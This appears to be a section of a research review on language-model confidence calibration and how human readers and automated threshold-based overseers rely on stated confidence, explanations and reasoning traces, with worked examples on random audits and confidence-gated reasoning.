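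In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, averaging ten forecasts from Qwen3 32B lowered the Brier score from 0.158 for a single forecast to 0.143, and raised AUROC from 0.661 to 0.700. When several forecasts are made of the same event, their average Brier score exceeds the Brier score of their mean by exactly the variance of the forecasts. If the single forecast was typical of the ten, the ten therefore differed from their mean by around 12 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the single forecast always used the model's most probable words, while the ten used random sampling.

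The spread of repeated forecasts was also a better guide to forecasting error than the model's stated confidence, though it was less useful for telling apart the most uncertain questions. A narrow spread is weaker evidence than a wide one. A model that gives a forecast of 95% every time has no spread and can still be wrong every time, because all its runs may rely on the same mistaken belief or misleading document. The spread measures only how much the procedure's results vary, so the real uncertainty may be much larger.

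Changing the wording can expose variation that repeating the same prompt misses. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models on ten-option academic questions and found that their mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. Asking for confidence in a different way changed the measures of overconfidence by less than 10 points for four of five models. Such a shift barely affects the conclusion that the models were badly overconfident, but even a 5-point shift would make the difference between 82% and 84% meaningless. Averages can also hide larger changes on single questions. In Filbry and colleagues' coherence tests, for example, Gemini gave 3% and 10% for two wordings of the same death toll.

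Rewording a scaffold could mean phrasing the sub-questions differently, reordering them or dividing the problem another way. No study seems to have varied a scaffold like this and compared the spread of the final probabilities with the number of digits reported. The test would need only a few dozen questions, because it measures how much each forecast moves and doesn't require waiting for outcomes.

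## How overseers read and use a model's stated confidence

A person overseeing a model may read its answer and reasoning and judge whether to trust it. An automated overseer may instead accept every answer whose stated confidence is above a fixed threshold and send the rest for checking. Scaffolds affect both kinds of oversight because they give the person more text to read and can shift the stated confidence that the program compares with its threshold.

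### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations. Their 301 participants each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was right. The questions came from exams in specialist subjects or from trivia quizzes.

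When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, while confidence computed from the models' internal word probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, which probably raises the models' AUROC somewhat, but the explanations evidently conveyed little of the information in those probabilities.

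In a second experiment, the models wrote that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, followed by a long rationale, a short one or none. People were more confident in answers with a short rationale than in those with none, and most confident with a long one. The AUROC of their confidence ratings was 0.54 with long rationales and 0.57 with none, so the extra text raised trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Both values are low partly because the researchers assigned the wording regardless of how confident the model was, so people who relied on "I am sure" were misled about the model's confidence. Because the models wrote these rationales after choosing an answer, the experiment tested the effects of length and wording, not of reasoning that had led to the answer.

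*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small experiment with about 27 participants, judging by its test statistics. Participants got 37.0% of questions right alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence rose. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. If that rate held for these questions, participants would have done much better by always following the AI, so they lost more accuracy through distrust than through excessive trust.

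Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, varied whether people saw an explanation at all. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people each answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. Some of its answers came with a paragraph of supporting details, some with links to sources, and some with both. The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy across the assistant's right and wrong answers.

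| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When people saw only an answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Agreement rose more for right answers, so accuracy went up slightly, but the paper doesn't report a significant difference between the two increases. Sources were more useful because they also lowered agreement with wrong answers.

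### Reasoning traces and planted errors

Unlike these experiments, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) showed people the reasoning that a model had produced before answering. It used DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates who knew the subjects but would struggle to solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Each group had 25 people.

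| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The paper concludes that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against an answer help people tell right from wrong. Its results are more favorable to traces than that conclusion suggests. People who saw a full trace accepted right answers about 15 percentage points more often and wrong answers no more often, and they made as many correct judgments as people who read arguments on both sides. Arguments on both sides lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points, but each acceptance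 rate is based on roughly 100 judgments, so that drop could easily be chance. The 15-point gain from traces is about twice its standard error, without accounting for each person having made several judgments.

Arguments for and against an answer may still suit an overseer who would rather reject good work than accept bad work. Readers were poor judges of whether a trace had helped them. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and their judgments were correct 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36%, and their judgments were correct 67% of the time.

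Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether readers notice errors in the reasoning steps themselves. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a situation, a model's moral verdict on it, and step-by-step reasoning for the verdict. In most cases, the researchers had planted an error in the reasoning. Participants reported an error in 16% of the cases with no planted error, compared with 39% of those where a necessary step was missing, 66% of those with an invented detail, and 69% of those with a contradiction.

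Park and colleagues found that missing steps were also the most common fault in the ordinary reasoning of six models. People reading fault trees had the same trouble noticing what a written breakdown left out. A scaffold's neat list of steps may therefore hide its most common kind of error from the person checking it.

Confident wording made readers less likely to report an error. An effect of this size would lower a detection rate of 60% to about 48%. Trust in the model and agreement with its verdict hardly changed. Park and colleagues also found that people who trusted the model more reported fewer errors, which they take as a sign of uncritical trust. But the same correlation would appear if people lost trust after finding an error. The experiment asked readers directly whether the reasoning contained an error, and readers who aren't asked may notice fewer errors.

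### When visible steps help

When a model shows its reasoning, readers can check it. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contained contradictions. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. The researchers didn't plant the contradictions, so agreement may have been lower simply because those questions were easier.

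Visible steps can also show people what to check. In an earlier part of the same study, ChatGPT calculated how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square, but it assumed the wrong board size. One participant first accepted the answer, then looked at the sources and found the mistake. In the main experiment, however, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, although people who open sources may be more careful anyway.

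The layout of the steps affects how many errors people find. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) showed 125 participants solutions to mathematics problems. They detected 73.5% of errors in an ordinary written chain of thought, 80.6% in an interactive version of it and 85.6% in an interactive graph of the steps. All the versions showed the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't test whether seeing the steps helps people find errors.

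Long reasoning traces are harder to use. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found them repetitive and badly organised. Some read the initial plan, others looked for key assumptions or signs that the model was struggling, and several turned to a web search or their own knowledge. Even a clear display may not change what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) matched each claim in an answer about research papers with its evidence, which lowered people's trust in the answers but not their reliance on them. The paper suggests that checking still took too much effort.

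A reader who judges an answer only by its steps will also make mistakes. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on valid solutions to grade-school maths problems gave invalid reasoning with 31.6% of their correct answers to the hardest problems. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that nine open models often settled on an answer internally before the written reasoning reached it, so the later steps may have contributed little. Steps are most useful to an overseer when they can be checked against something outside the trace, such as a source, a calculation or a test.

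### Confidence displayed to readers

An interface could show readers the model's confidence for the whole answer or for each part. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested these displays on 192 people, who answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a model that was right on four of them. One group saw no confidence information, a second saw a single figure for the whole response, and a third saw individual words shaded by their probability. The fourth saw the response as a graph of arguments for and against a central claim, with a confidence figure for each.

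Participants could open links or search the web before answering. Those who saw the graph searched on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for those who saw no confidence figures. They also opened fewer links, although the paper reports inconsistent rates. The graph group searched on 34% of the questions the model got wrong and 16% of those it got right, while the group without confidence figures showed no significant difference. The graph may therefore have led people to check less but choose better what to check. It didn't improve their accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

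Shading individual words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, again without making people more accurate. The displays also differed in layout and in their method of estimating confidence, so the results can't be attributed to the level of detail alone.

An AI's high confidence can also make people more confident in their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The type of explanation made no difference. Koch's *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes another experiment, *As Confidence Aligns*, in which people's confidence in their own judgment followed the AI's and stayed high after the AI was gone.

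How often people rely on confident wording also varies by language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited three groups of 45 bilingual people, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the start of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on replies with strongly confident wording 55% of the time in French, 62% in German, 66% in English and 79% in Japanese.

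In a separate test on exam questions, GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of its strongly worded English answers and 15% of its Japanese ones. Multiplying these error rates by the reliance rates gives an estimated chance of 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese that someone relies on a wrong answer when the wording is strong. The estimate combines two kinds of question and doesn't measure the effect of reasoning. Still, it means an overseer can't assume a confidence phrase will have the same effect after translation.

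Wording that matches a model's internal confidence could help readers. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases where the two happened to match. Readers' calibration and AUROC both improved, but their own answers to the exam questions didn't get more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if the reader has no better answer and no way to check.

### A fixed threshold on a shifted scale

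A program that compares confidence with a threshold isn't swayed by length or tone, but it is fully exposed to shifts in the numbers. Suppose that checking an answer costs 1 unit and always reveals an error, while an error that slips through costs 5. Accepting an answer with probability p of being right has an expected cost of 5(1 − p), so the overseer should accept when

$$5(1-p)<1,\qquad\text{that is, } p>0.8$$

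and is indifferent at exactly 80%. Say the program accepts everything at 80% or above.

In the earlier example, the model stated 90% confidence in 50 answers, of which 45 were right, and 30% confidence in another 50, of which 15 were right. The program accepts only the first 50, which include 5 errors. If a new scaffold raises the stated confidence to 99% for the first group and 80% for the second without changing any answer, the program accepts all 100, including 40 errors. The table shows two other cases.

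| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Answers accepted | Errors accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 0 | 0.81 | 50 | 5 | 75 |
| 99% and 80% | about 0.30 | 0.81 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| 75% and 15% | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 60% on all | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The scaffold that raises confidence ranks the answers exactly as before, but the program does worse with it than it would by checking every answer without confidence figures. A scaffold that lowers confidence to 75% and 15% wastes effort but lets no errors through. If an error is worse than an extra check, a scaffold that understates confidence, as some fault-finding prompts do, is therefore safer than one that overstates it.

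An overseer can avoid the problem by using confidence only to rank the answers and always checking the least confident half. This rule accepts 50 answers and 5 errors in each of the first three cases. But it accepts half the answers however bad they are, so if the model gets worse at everything, more errors are accepted and the overseer still checks only half the answers. A threshold on recalibrated confidence can send more answers for checking when this happens, provided that the overseer keeps the recalibration up to date.

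### One record for each model and scaffold

Overseers can reasonably treat a model and its scaffold as a single system, with its own record of past confidences and outcomes. Recalibration fitted to that record applies to that combination. Just asking for the confidence in a second message nearly doubled GPT-3.5's ECE on trivia, and more reasoning effort made two commercial models more overconfident on obscure facts. A new model version, a reworded prompt, a different checklist or a larger reasoning allowance should therefore count as a new system until a fresh sample of graded answers shows that calibration hasn't changed.

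A hundred graded answers can be enough to fit a two-parameter formula such as Platt scaling, but they leave the error rate among accepted answers quite uncertain. If 50 answers pass the threshold for acceptance and 5 are wrong, the observed error rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 22%. Even if none of the 50 were wrong, the true error rate could still be around 6%. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of accepted answers are wrong, an overseer would need to check about 300 of them and find no errors. The overseer should run this test on answers that weren't used to fit the formula, since a formula usually performs better on the answers it was fitted to.

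An overseer who looked only at ECE would prefer the flat 60% in the table to useful but badly scaled confidence, and one who looked only at AUROC would miss the danger in the 99% and 80% figures. A report on a scaffold should give both metrics, along with the share of answers accepted at the threshold in use and the error rate among those answers. The last two figures describe the results overseers will get in practice and make it easier to compare scaffolds that change accuracy.

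Some replies contain no usable confidence figure. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* records separately how often each model gives a figure that a program can read, and excludes combinations where this happens less than 80% of the time. In practice, an overseer can't exclude them. If the missing figures come mainly from hard questions, a record built only from readable replies will be too favourable. Replies without a figure should therefore go to a checker, and their outcomes should be added to the record.

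### Random checks on accepted work

An overseer who checks only low-confidence answers learns nothing about the others. If the 90% group becomes right only 70% of the time, its errors triple, but the overseer sees no change. The case with 99% and 80% is worse, because every answer passes the threshold and the checking stops. Such an overseer therefore collects less evidence of overconfidence as a model becomes more overconfident.

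Overseers can detect overconfidence in the answers they accept by checking a random sample of them. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, half with a stated confidence of 90% and half with 30%, and the overseer checks all of the low-confidence answers and a random tenth of the high-confidence ones. If the 90% figure is accurate, the 50 high-confidence checks should turn up about 5 errors. If accuracy in that group has dropped to 70%, they should turn up about 15, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

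The overseer also needs to weight the random sample correctly in the record. In this example, the overseer has checked 550 answers and found 195 of them right, an apparent accuracy of 35%, but the true figure is 60%. Each checked answer in the high group stands for ten, so counting it ten times gives 450 right answers from that group. Adding the 150 from the low group gives 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. Without these weights, a formula fitted to all the checked answers would mainly match the low group.

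A random check is useful only if it establishes whether the work is right. Asking a second model may not be enough, since reviewing models often make the same mistakes. The experiments on readers suggest that seeing the first model's reasoning and confidence can also influence the checker's verdict. A checker who starts from the task, a test or an outside source gives more independent evidence.

### New tasks and missing outcomes

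Recalibration still works when the mix of tasks changes, as long as the accuracy at a given confidence stays the same. If tasks get harder and the model gives more answers at 30%, but its answers at 90% are still right 90% of the time, the overseer can keep the same threshold and will have more answers to check. But if answers at 90% are now right only half the time, the formula still returns 90%, and the overseer accepts those answers even though half are wrong.

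The second kind of change is a realistic danger because models adjust their confidence too little for difficulty. Wang and colleagues found this when they tested a calibration-trained model on harder mathematics problems. An overseer who watched only the confidence figures would have seen a small dip, and a correction formula fitted on the easier problems would have left most of the new overconfidence in place. Overseers need graded answers from the new tasks to catch such a change, so it is sensible to check all or most of the first answers of any new kind and to check fewer only as results come in.

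Outcomes sometimes arrive too late to be useful. By the time a forecast about next year resolves, the developer has probably replaced the model that made it. For other work, such as judging which research plan is better, nobody may ever learn the right answer. Without known answers, overseers can't fit a formula or measure ECE or AUROC.

When overseers can't check the real answers, they can mix in similar tasks with known answers, or plant errors, as Park and colleagues did, and count how many the reviewer catches. Repeating the question or checking whether related probabilities are coherent can also expose unreliable confidence figures. These methods don't show that confidence is calibrated on the real task, since planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones and a model can repeat the same mistake consistently. The error rate at an 80% confidence threshold therefore remains unknown,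 so stated confidence shouldn't be the reason for skipping a check.

### Deciding when to reason for longer

Overseers can also use a model's confidence to decide where to use more computation. In *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) had three open models answer each question directly, then answer again with extended reasoning if confidence in the first answer fell below a threshold. They tested this on about 10,000 questions from seven sets, with subjects including common sense, law-school admission tests, mathematics and graduate-level science.

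They compared stated confidence with three signals that use the model's word probabilities. The *margin* is the difference in probability between the model's first and second choices. *P(True)* is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is true or false. *Perplexity* reflects how improbable the wording of the answer was to the model.

They used a random tenth of the questions to choose the threshold that produced the least text while keeping accuracy within 1 point of always reasoning. They then applied it to the remaining questions, and repeated the procedure 100 times. The table compares stated confidence with one of the better signals for each model, and with an ideal rule that triggers reasoning exactly when the direct answer is wrong. Savings are the share of the extra text required by always reasoning that each method avoids.

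| Model | Rule | Questions given reasoning | Extra text saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | Stated confidence | 99% | under 1% |
| | Margin | 68% | 13% |
| | Ideal rule | 46% | 39% |
| Qwen3 32B | Stated confidence | 99% | under 1% |
| | P(True) | 74% | 19% |
| | Ideal rule | 32% | 51% |
| Qwen3 8B | Stated confidence | 100% | under 1% |
| | P(True) | 91% | 7% |
| | Ideal rule | 42% | 45% |

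Stated confidence let the models skip almost no reasoning. The paper emphasises that the best signals let the two larger models skip reasoning on about 26% to 32% of questions. But the amount of text fell by only 13% to 19%, probably because the skipped questions were easy and the model would have reasoned only briefly on them. No signal worked best for every model, so a developer would have to test the signals on each model. For Qwen3 32B, margin and perplexity saved no reasoning under this procedure.

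The benefit also depended on the task. On some sets of common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the larger models could generate 30% to 50% less text without losing accuracy, when the researchers chose thresholds using all the questions in a set. On grade-school maths, direct answers were so often wrong that the models could skip little reasoning.

A low confidence in the direct answer isn't quite the right signal for this decision. What matters is how much reasoning would raise the chance of being right:

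$$\text{reason when } V\,(p_{\text{reasoned}}-p_{\text{direct}})>C$$

where V is the value of a right answer and C the cost of the extra reasoning. Suppose reasoning would raise the chance from 30% to 35% on an obscure fact, and from 60% to 90% on a calculation. A confidence threshold of 50% would pay for reasoning on the fact and skip it on the calculation, which is the wrong way round.

Even the ideal rule in the table makes this mistake, because it applies reasoning to every question the model would otherwise get wrong, including those on which reasoning doesn't help. Depending on the model, 33% to 38% of the questions given reasoning under that rule were still answered wrong. A better rule would need estimates of both probabilities. The confidence that Finlay and colleagues trained their models to state before reasoning estimates the first, the chance of success with reasoning. A sample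 of questions answered with and without reasoning could supply the rest by showing how often reasoning corrects a wrong answer for each kind of task and level of confidence.
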